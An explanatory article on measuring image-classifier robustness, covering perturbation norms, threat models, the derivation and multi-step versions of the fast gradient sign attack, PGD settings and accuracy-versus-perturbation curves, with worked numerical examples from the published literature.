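# Measuring the robustness of image classifiers: the fast gradient sign attack, adversarial training and accuracy-versus-perturbation curves

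## Classifiers, perturbations and what robust accuracy means

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "terrier" or "fire engine". A classifier that is very accurate on ordinary photographs can still fail on photographs that someone has deliberately altered, often by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving the right answer when images are altered in this way. To measure it, researchers attack the classifier with an algorithm that searches for a damaging alteration of each test image, then count the images that the classifier still gets right. A high count does not prove that the classifier is robust, because the search may have been too weak to find damaging alterations that exist.

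### Images, logits and the input gradient

A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel in a greyscale image and three in a colour image, for red, green and blue. Common file formats store each number in 8 bits, which allows whole values from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 scales them to the interval [0, 1]. The values can be listed in a single row as a vector x with m entries, where m is 784 for a 28 × 28 pixel greyscale image and 3,072 for a 32 × 32 pixel colour image.

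The network turns this vector into K numbers called logits, one for each class. Here f(x) denotes the logits and c(x) denotes the predicted class, which is the class with the largest logit. The probability of each class is e raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these powers over all classes. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose true class is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of y. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, the image shows a cat, and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The probability of "cat" is then 0.665 and the loss is 0.41. If a change to the pixels moves the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.405, the loss rises to 0.90 and the prediction becomes "dog".

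Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). This input gradient has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. If an entry is 2, raising the value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02, provided the loss is nearly linear over that step. The input gradient takes little compute to obtain, because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training, computes it as well. Both the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, use the input gradient.

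### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. For an image x of true class y, the image x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example if δ is no larger than a perturbation budget ε, every value of x′ lies in [0, 1], and c(x′) ≠ y. This definition assumes that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, so y is still the right answer for x′.

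"No larger than ε" is defined only once we choose a norm, a way to express the size of δ as a single number. Most of the literature on images uses one of two norms.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δⱼ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₘ²).

The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and ℓ0, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many values change at all.

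Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, about 3% of the full range, an attacker may change a pixel's red value from 120 on the 0–255 scale to anything between 112 and 128. The same limit applies independently to every colour value of every pixel. A value of 3 can move only within 0 to 11, because the result must remain a valid image. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a small colour image by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker change only three values, each from 0 to 1, the full range. An ℓ∞ budget this small therefore allows only faint changes, though to every value at once, while the ℓ2 budget also allows a few conspicuous ones.

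### Origins

Attacks on learned classifiers predate the current interest in deep networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, used gradient descent on the classifier's score, within a maximum distance from the original sample. They got malicious PDF files past detectors and made a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, misclassify a handwritten "3" as a "7". Their ℓ1 limit for the digit was equivalent to turning about twenty pixels from black to white. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted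 to find out what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter a prediction. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible. Biggio's group had looked for the most confident error within a fixed distance, whereas Szegedy's group looked for the shortest distance that would produce a given error, as minimum-norm attacks still do.

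### What a threat model fixes

A claim of robustness always depends on a threat model, which describes the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For an image classifier, the capabilities are specified by a norm and a budget. Without a threat model, they argue, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. A counterexample must also fall within the threat model, so an adversarial example at 16/255 does not refute a claim about 8/255, though it may be interesting in its own right.

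An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradients. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) defines a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the model and cannot query it, while other definitions allow queries that return a label or a set of probabilities. White-box testing is the more demanding standard, because a model that truly withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less and has the same budget, but a model that withstands a black-box attacker may still fail against a white-box one.

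The description of the attacker should not normally include the amount of computation. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. The number of steps, the number of restarts and the choice of loss make up the search effort, and a defender cannot count on the attacker to keep it low. Search effort is easy to confuse with the perturbation budget, since raising either one tends to lower the measured accuracy. More search effort gives a better estimate of robust accuracy at the same budget, whereas a larger budget changes the quantity being estimated.

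### Targeted and untargeted goals

An untargeted attack on an image of class y succeeds if it finds any permitted x′ with c(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack fixes a wrong class t beforehand and succeeds only if c(x′) = t. Any perturbation that achieves the targeted goal also achieves the untargeted one, but not the other way round.

Surviving targeted attacks is a weaker claim for a defence than surviving untargeted ones. For example, a classifier might give a photograph of a Norfolk terrier a logit of 9 for "Norfolk terrier", 8.5 for "Norwich terrier" and −2 for "fire engine". A perturbation that lowers the leading logit by 0.3 and raises the runner-up by 0.3 causes an error, but to get "fire engine" the attacker has to close a gap of 11. A tester who tries only "fire engine" may well record the image as safe, although a very slight change would make the model misclassify it. With 1,000 classes,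 one randomly chosen target per image covers one of 999 possible errors, and a model is robust to untargeted attacks only if it resists all 999.

Kannan and colleagues tested their defence with targeted attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, following a recommendation by Athalye and colleagues. One reason to use targeted attacks there is that an untargeted attack can succeed by confusing two very similar breeds of dog, which is hardly a meaningful failure. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) replied that the recommendation concerned the evaluation of attacks. An attack that can produce a chosen class is stronger than one that can produce only some error, so a targeted success is good evidence for an attack, but this does not necessarily make a targeted failure good evidence for a defence.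 The reply seems right. The problem with dog breeds comes from ImageNet's fine-grained labels, and a tester who finds such confusions trivial could merge the similar classes and still use untargeted attacks.

Targeted results also need care because they can be reported as either the share of images classified as the target class or the share still classified correctly. The two need not add up to 100%, since an image can end up in another wrong class. When Engstrom and colleagues attacked a publicly released model with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, 98.6% of the images were classified as the target, 0.6% kept the right label and 0.8% ended up in another wrong class. Their untargeted attack left 0.1% correct. The choice between a targeted and an untargeted attack hardly matters for a model this weak, but it can matter a great deal for a partly robust one.

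With an ideal search, an untargeted attack succeeds whenever a targeted one does. Real searches can miss adversarial examples, and Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run. Many untargeted attacks lower the confidence in the correct class, whereas targeted attacks raise the confidence in another class, so the two can arrive at different perturbations.

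### True and measured robust accuracy

Take n test images x₁, …, xₙ with true classes y₁, …, yₙ, and call a perturbation δ permitted if it respects the budget and leaves a valid image. For untargeted attacks, the true robust accuracy at budget ε is

R(ε) = (1/n) × the number of images i for which c(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for *every* permitted δ.

At ε = 0 only δ = 0 remains, so R(0) is the clean accuracy, the ordinary accuracy on unaltered images. Since a larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does, R can never rise as ε grows. Now let an attack A return one permitted perturbation δᵢ for each image. The measured robust accuracy is

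R_A(ε) = (1/n) × the number of images i for which c(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ.

If an image is classified correctly under every permitted perturbation, it is also classified correctly under the one that A returns, so R(ε) ≤ R_A(ε) for any attack A. A security evaluation curve, or simply the curve, plots measured values of R_A(ε) against ε.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 95 of 100 test images. For 60 of those 95, an adversarial example exists within the budget, but the attack finds it for only 40. The measured robust accuracy is 55% and the true one is 35%, but the tester knows only the measured figure. As Engstrom and colleagues put it, empirical evaluations give upper bounds on robustness, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

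Computing R(ε) directly is infeasible for networks of ordinary size. At ε = 8/255 each 8-bit value can take up to 17 levels, so a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Random sampling is not an adequate substitute because it can miss rare errors. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Deliberate search finds errors that random sampling misses. In an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, accuracy was 51% under heavy random noise but 0% under much smaller adversarial changes.

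Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on R(ε) by showing, for particular images, that no permitted perturbation causes an error. According to Carlini and colleagues, the robustness that such proofs could guarantee in 2019 was often orders of magnitude smaller than what the best unproven defences appeared to have. With a gap that large, a defence's measured robustness could be much higher than its true robustness.

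### Why anyone uses a norm bound

Someone who wants to fool a road-sign detector has no reason to keep each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Kannan and colleagues say that the ℓ∞ bound is a simplified task, chosen because it suits benchmarks, and that realistic attackers would probably use methods that norms describe badly. Norms also measure visual similarity poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but can change values along a sharp edge by almost the whole range. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, however, can turn any image uniform grey, so that no classifier can beat guessing.

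A norm bound defines the permitted images precisely, so two groups can test two models against the same set, and anyone can check whether a supposed adversarial example belongs to it. Carlini and colleagues add that a model which fails under a norm bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too, although a model that succeeds under the bound may still fail under them. This argument is persuasive when the attacker can edit the image file, but less so when the attacker has to work through a camera with a sticker or a printed object and cannot set each pixel at will. Robust accuracy under a norm bound is best read as the result of a standardised test, which does not translate directly into the risk that a deployed system runs.

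### Three datasets and their usual budgets

Most published results come from three collections of labelled images. The budgets below are for the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset | Content | Values per image | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale, 10 classes | 784 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 3,072 | 8/255 (about 0.03) |
| ImageNet | Colour photographs, 1,000 classes | About 150,000 at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels | 4/255 (about 0.016) now; 16/255 (about 0.063) in 2018 |

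The perturbation budget for MNIST is nearly ten times that for CIFAR-10 because MNIST images tolerate larger changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observe that MNIST pixels are essentially binary and that people can easily read the digits under large perturbations. At ε = 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so rounding every value to 0 or 1 would completely restore a purely black-and-white digit. Natural photographs lack this safety margin because their intermediate shades carry information, so good results on MNIST are weak evidence about photographs.

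The conventional ε for ImageNet has changed over time. Kannan and colleagues used 16/255 in 2018, Carlini and colleagues used 8/255 as their example for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses 4/255. An 8-bit value can take up to 33 levels at 16/255 but at most 9 at 4/255. A model that keeps 50% accuracy at 4/255 may keep almost none at 16/255, so an ImageNet figure reported without its ε cannot be compared with other results.

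## The fast gradient sign attack and its multi-step versions

An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget wants the permitted δ that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, treat FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD as approximate solutions to this problem, which is usually intractable to solve exactly. FGSM computes the input gradient once, while the other two recompute it after every small step.

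### Deriving the one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues obtained FGSM by replacing the loss with its linear approximation around the clean image. Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). For small δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₘδₘ.

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. An ℓ∞ bound lets each δⱼ range from −ε to ε whatever the other entries do, which means that the attacker can maximise each product gⱼδⱼ on its own. Its largest possible value is ε|gⱼ|, which δⱼ = ε gives where gⱼ is positive and δⱼ = −ε where gⱼ is negative. Hence

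δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₘ|), or ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. A pixel value with a gradient entry of 0.001 moves just as far as one with an entry of 5. Under an ℓ2 bound the entries of δ share one total length, so it pays to spend more of it on the sensitive pixels, and the best choice is δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂.

Some values of x + δ may fall outside [0, 1]. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) implements the whole attack in three lines of code, which take the sign of the gradient, add ε times that sign to the image, and clip the result to [0, 1]. The argument above still holds after clipping, because each value moves as far as the range allows in the direction given by the sign of the gradient.

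Small errors in such code can distort the measured robustness. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) warn in the *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that a good benchmark result may reflect either a robust model or a weak implementation of the attack. Their printed formula for FGSM omits the sign function. Code that followed it literally would move each value by ε times a gradient entry. This may be a tiny fraction of ε, so the model would look more robust than it is.

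### A linear classifier, where the step is exact

Consider a classifier for two classes that computes a score s = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b and predicts the first class if s is positive. For an image of the first class the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises as s falls. The attacker therefore wants to lower s, and FGSM does so by subtracting ε from every value with a positive weight and adding ε to every value with a negative one. The score falls by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and no other perturbation within the budget lowers it further. The prediction changes as soon as ε exceeds

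|s| / ‖w‖₁,

the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose four pixel values have weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1) and the score is 0.12. The absolute weights add up to 1, so, ignoring clipping, the prediction flips once ε exceeds 0.12. At ε = 0.13 the perturbation is (−0.13, 0.13, −0.13, 0.13), which changes the score by −0.065 − 0.039 − 0.013 − 0.013 = −0.13 and leaves it at −0.01. An attacker who could alter only the first value, which has the largest weight, would have to lower it by more than 0.24. Clipping can raise the threshold a little. If the third value were already 0, it could not fall, and the other three, with a total absolute weight of 0.9, would require an ε of about 0.133.

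With more than two classes, the attacker needs the logit of some wrong class k to exceed that of the true class y. For each k, the required budget is the gap between the two logits divided by the ℓ1 norm of the difference between their weight vectors, and the attacker's minimum budget is the smallest of these values. FGSM may fail at that budget even though every logit is linear. The cross-entropy gradient combines the directions of all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities, and the signs of the combination may not match those of any single direction.

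### Why many small changes add up

FGSM shifts the score of a linear classifier by ε × a × m, where a is the average absolute weight and m is the number of input values. The shift grows in proportion to m, even though no single value changes by more than ε. With a = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 0.25 for the 784 values of an MNIST digit, 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 picture, and 47 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

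If every value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of m. For the CIFAR-10 picture, the shift would be about 0.017 if all weights had the same size, 55 times smaller than the shift FGSM produces with the same ε. Training on noisy images gives little protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, on digits with random noise of ±ε in every pixel, and FGSM still caused errors on 86.2% of the test images.

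The same group ran FGSM against several undefended models. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier with no hidden layer misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. An ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. This ε applies to preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it cannot be compared directly with a figure such as 8/255 on the [0, 1] scale.

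FGSM damages some undefended models much more than others. The small convolutional network in Inkawhich's tutorial still classified 32.5% of MNIST digits correctly at ε = 0.25, about three times the maxout network's accuracy.

### How far the linear explanation reaches

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas researchers had previously suspected extreme nonlinearity. Designers build networks from mostly linear parts because such networks are easy to train, but a network that is nearly linear around an image has the same weakness as a linear classifier with many inputs.

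Several observations fit this account. A single linear step fools deep networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's logits along the FGSM direction, the lines were visibly piecewise linear, and the prediction stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. Errors also tend to carry over from one model to another, as expected if models trained on the same task learn similar weights. On adversarial digits that both the maxout network and the softmax classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre, agreed on 54.3% of their shared errors. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis does not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes.

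In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object to the part about dimension because the clean score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the adversarial shift to the score stays constant. They tested this with a linear support vector machine that separates 3s from 7s, using 28 × 28 images and the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. To make 99% of the test digits fail, they needed perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both correspond to a root-mean-square change of 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

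They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of every 100 × 100 image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel in the right half equal weight. An attacker who follows the gradient has to turn the right half mid-grey before the prediction changes, and by then a person would also be unsure of the class. Adding more such pixels would raise the margin and the sum of the weights in proportion, so the change per pixel needed to flip the prediction would stay at 0.5.

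Tanay and Griffin argue that the class boundary lies close to the data because it has tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary. For example, suppose each input has two values, x₁, which is 1 in one class and 0 in the other, and x₂, which is always 0.5. The score x₁ − 0.5 has a margin of 0.5 and a flipping budget of 0.5. The score x₁ − 0.5 + 9(x₂ − 0.5) gives identical results on all the data, but its weights add up to 10, so changing each value by just over 0.05 is enough to flip its sign.

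This example is also linear, so the dispute is over whether linearity and many inputs are enough by themselves. The objection is convincing on that point, because robustness depends on the margin relative to the weights, and the number of pixels does not determine it. The experiments with digits are weaker evidence about deep networks on photographs, where the perturbations are far fainter and look quite different, as Tanay and Griffin themselves stress.

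Even for deep networks that are nearly linear close to an image, the linear approximation gets worse with distance from the image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that damaging perturbations correlated less with the gradient at the clean image as the perturbations grew, and some pointed partly against that gradient.

### When a full step goes too far

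FGSM takes one step of length ε in every pixel and never checks the loss along the way. If the loss curves, the step can pass over a region of errors and end beyond it. Let t be the length of a step in the FGSM direction, and suppose that the logit of the best wrong class minus that of the right class is

−0.3 + 40t − 1000t².

On the clean image, the right class leads by 0.3. At t = 0.02 the wrong class leads by 0.1, so FGSM succeeds with a budget of 0.02. At t = 0.04 the right class leads by 0.3 again and FGSM fails, although the linear approximation predicted a lead of 1.3 for the wrong class. The larger budget still permits the perturbation of size 0.02 that works.

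Something similar happens on real networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier, with a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Accuracy was 30.8% at ε = 2/255, 27.2% at both 4/255 and 8/255, and 29.5% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, so the increase at 16/255 shows that the attack missed adversarial examples within its range. Ordinary FGSM also gained little from a larger ε, and the classifier's error rate stayed between 63% and 69% for every ε from 2/255 to 32/255.

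Accuracy under FGSM does fall at still larger budgets. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that it stayed roughly level up to 32/255 and then fell almost to zero at 128/255. They attribute the fall to the perturbation, which by then has destroyed the content of the picture so that people cannot recognise it either.

An attacker can fix the most serious part of the problem with little extra computation by trying several step lengths up to ε and keeping any that causes an error. This still searches only one line through the permitted region. Recomputing the gradient along the way lets the attack change direction.

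### The basic iterative method and PGD

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" introduced the basic iterative method, which applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step and, after each step, clips every pixel value to within ε of the original. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1/255 per step and, with ε measured in units of 1/255, set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps for a budget of 8/255 and 20 for 16/255, a few more than needed to reach the edge of the permitted region.

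Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adds a random start and restarts. It is called descent because it minimises the negative of the loss. The procedure for an ℓ∞ budget is as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each value of the image and clip the result to [0, 1].
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by the step size α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.
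4. Project the result onto the budget: wherever a value is now more than ε away from the original xⱼ, replace it with xⱼ − ε or xⱼ + ε, whichever is nearer.
5. Clip every value to [0, 1].
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the run has made N steps.
7. Start again from step 1 with new random numbers, for R runs in all, and count the image as misclassified if any run produced an error.

The basic iterative method omits step 1, begins at the clean image and makes a single run.

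With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a run might start a pixel whose original value is 120 (on the 0–255 scale) at 125. If the gradient entry is positive, the value goes to 127. A second positive entry would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. If the entry then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value goes back to 126. FGSM would have moved the pixel from 120 to 128 or 112 in one step. Other norms need a different step and a different projection. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general form, in which each step follows the steepest direction for the norm in use. For ℓ2, this direction is the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

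Small steps also prevent the overshoot in the example above. With a budget of 0.04 and steps of 0.006 from the clean image, t increases to 0.006, 0.012, 0.018 and then 0.024, where the slope has turned negative. It then alternates between 0.018 and 0.024, and the wrong class leads at both. Kurakin and colleagues likewise observed that iterative attacks do not always end on the border of the permitted region.

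On photographs, multi-step attacks can be much stronger than a single step. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 to attack an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its accuracy fell to 27.5% under FGSM, 1.2% under PGD with 7 steps and 0.8% with 20. FGSM therefore missed errors on more than a quarter of the test images. They also found that the FGSM direction sometimes raised the loss faster close to the image, but PGD always reached a higher loss at the edge of the allowed region.

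### Settings that change the search effort

Even with the budget fixed, a tester using PGD must still choose the number of steps, the step size, the number of runs and the loss. Mądry and colleagues varied two of these on an MNIST network they had trained on PGD examples, keeping ε at 0.3.

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
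| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

All five figures are upper bounds on the same true robust accuracy, and the last is the tightest. It is 6.3 percentage points lower than the FGSM figure but takes far more computation, with 2,000 gradient computations per image.

More steps strengthen the attack until the loss levels off. For a defence in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowered the accuracy only marginally. After such a plateau, running the same attack for longer will cause few further errors, though a different starting point or loss function may still cause more.

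The step size has to suit the number of steps. Ten steps of 1/255 from the clean image can change a value by at most 10/255, so an attack with a nominal budget of 16/255 would test only part of that budget. A run that starts near one end of a pixel's allowed range needs a total of about 2ε to reach the other end. The 7 steps of 2/255 that Mądry and colleagues used in training at ε = 8/255 add up to 14/255, enough to reach the edge from the centre but not to cross the whole range. Very large steps bring back the overshoot. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, describe iterative attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to step size. They instead draw the step size at random, which gave better results than classical PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation.

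The loss of a neural network has many local maxima within the permitted region, and *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) describes random restarts as an attempt to keep a search from getting stuck in one of them. If a single run has a 10% chance of finding an error on some image, 20 independent runs from random starting points have an 88% chance. This holds only if the tester counts the image as misclassified when any run succeeds, since averaging the runs would leave the figure at 10%. The main results in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) averaged several runs. A new evaluation with three random starts per image raised the attack's success rates but did not change the ranking of the models.

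The importance of restarts is less clear. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. Yet running PGD 20 times instead of once lowered the accuracy of their own MNIST model by 2.8 points. The two findings are compatible because, on a borderline image, two maxima with almost the same loss can lie on opposite sides of the class boundary.

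Other evidence also favours restarts for models trained to be robust. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while an outside evaluator who added 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. He used 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so some of that drop may be chance. Restarts can mislead if the classifier is random. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness* points out that such a classifier will eventually misclassify even an unaltered image if tested often enough, and a tester who counts any single failure would mistake this for a successful attack.

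The choice of loss can matter more than all of these. Kurakin and colleagues ran two iterative attacks on undefended Inception v3 at 16/255 with the same step size and number of steps. The attack that raised the loss for the true class left 25.9% of the images correctly classified, while the one that lowered the loss for the least likely class left 0.7%. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most 0.7%, and the first attack had missed adversarial examples for nearly all the images it left correctly classified. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the loss made little difference. With 40 steps and one run, accuracy was 93.2% with cross-entropy, 92.7% with a targeted attack and 94.0% with a loss based on the gap between logits. A tester cannot know beforehand how much the loss will matter for a given model, so AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, uses more than one.

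## How an accuracy-versus-perturbation curve is built

A PGD run with well-chosen settings estimates a model's robust accuracy at one perturbation budget, and many papers report little more than that. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences of 2019 and 2020 in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. Twelve gave results for only one budget, and just five examined budgets extensively. A security evaluation curve shows robust accuracy across the whole range of budgets. A tester can build one by attacking the model again at each budget or by finding the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image.

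### Origins in security evaluation

The idea of measuring a classifier's performance as the attacker's power grows comes from work on spam filters and malware detectors. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first appeared in 2014) sets out a general framework for it. The designer fixes a threat model, derives the best attack under it, and measures the classifier's performance against that attack. If the attacker's capability is a number, the designer repeats the measurement at increasing values. A value of zero gives the ordinary evaluation without an attacker.

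The first example is a linear spam filter that gives each word a weight, positive for words typical of spam. The attacker may insert or disguise up to a fixed number of words per message. The best attack goes through the words from largest absolute weight to smallest, inserting missing words with negative weights and disguising present words with positive ones, until it reaches the limit. The experiment compared eight filters (two learning algorithms, each with four vocabulary sizes), trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000. Without an attack, all eight performed very similarly. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates and reached zero at between 30 and 50 changed words. A logistic regression filter with 20,000 words clearly did best throughout, which nobody could have predicted from the results without an attack.

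In the 2013 evasion work, Biggio and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for malicious PDF files. The horizontal axis was the number of keywords the attacker could add to a file, from 0 to 50. The vertical axis was the share of malicious files that the detector missed, with its threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. Linear support vector machines missed almost all malicious files after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks seemed much more robust because their scores were nearly flat in places, which stopped gradient descent after a few steps. The attack did better with an extra term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files. Even these early curves therefore depended on the attack as well as the classifier.

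Biggio and Roli later called such plots "security evaluation curves". They illustrated them with two hypothetical classifiers, one more accurate on clean data but losing accuracy faster under attack.

### The curve as a distribution of distances

For each test image xᵢ, let dᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it, and let dᵢ = 0 if the model already gets the clean image wrong. A budget of ε permits this perturbation whenever dᵢ ≤ ε. The image therefore withstands every permitted perturbation exactly when dᵢ > ε, and the true robust accuracy is

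R(ε) = (1/n) × the number of images i for which dᵢ > ε.

This is the same quantity as the R(ε) of the first section, written in terms of distances, and 1 − R(ε) is the cumulative distribution function of those distances. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also defines robust accuracy for each class separately. Per-class curves can show, for instance, that a model's accuracy on cats falls at a much smaller perturbation budget than its accuracy on trucks.

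Suppose that ten test images have distances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 20, in units of 1/255.

| ε (in 1/255) | Images with a larger distance | Accuracy | Error | Success rate on the nine images classified correctly at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 60% | 40% | 33% |
| 8 | 4 | 40% | 60% | 56% |
| 16 | 1 | 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

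The complete curve is a staircase that drops by 10 percentage points at each positive distance. For example, accuracy falls to 50% at ε = 5 and stays there until ε reaches 7.

Some papers report the median distance, which is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, instead of an accuracy at a fixed budget. Both can be read from the same curve. Dong and colleagues give both for CIFAR-10 models under the basic iterative method. A network trained on PGD examples had a median distance of 0.030 and an accuracy of 48.3% at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. A network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, had a median distance of 0.037 and an accuracy of 56.8% at the same budget.

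For a linear classifier with two classes, exact formulas give the distances without an attack. The previous section derived |s|/‖w‖₁ for the ℓ∞ norm, where s is the score and w the weights. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, add |s|/‖w‖₂ for ℓ2 and |s|/‖w‖∞ for ℓ1, where ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute weight. With weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 and a score of 0.12, the three distances are 0.12, 0.2 and 0.24, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The three divisors are the same for every image, so changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally.

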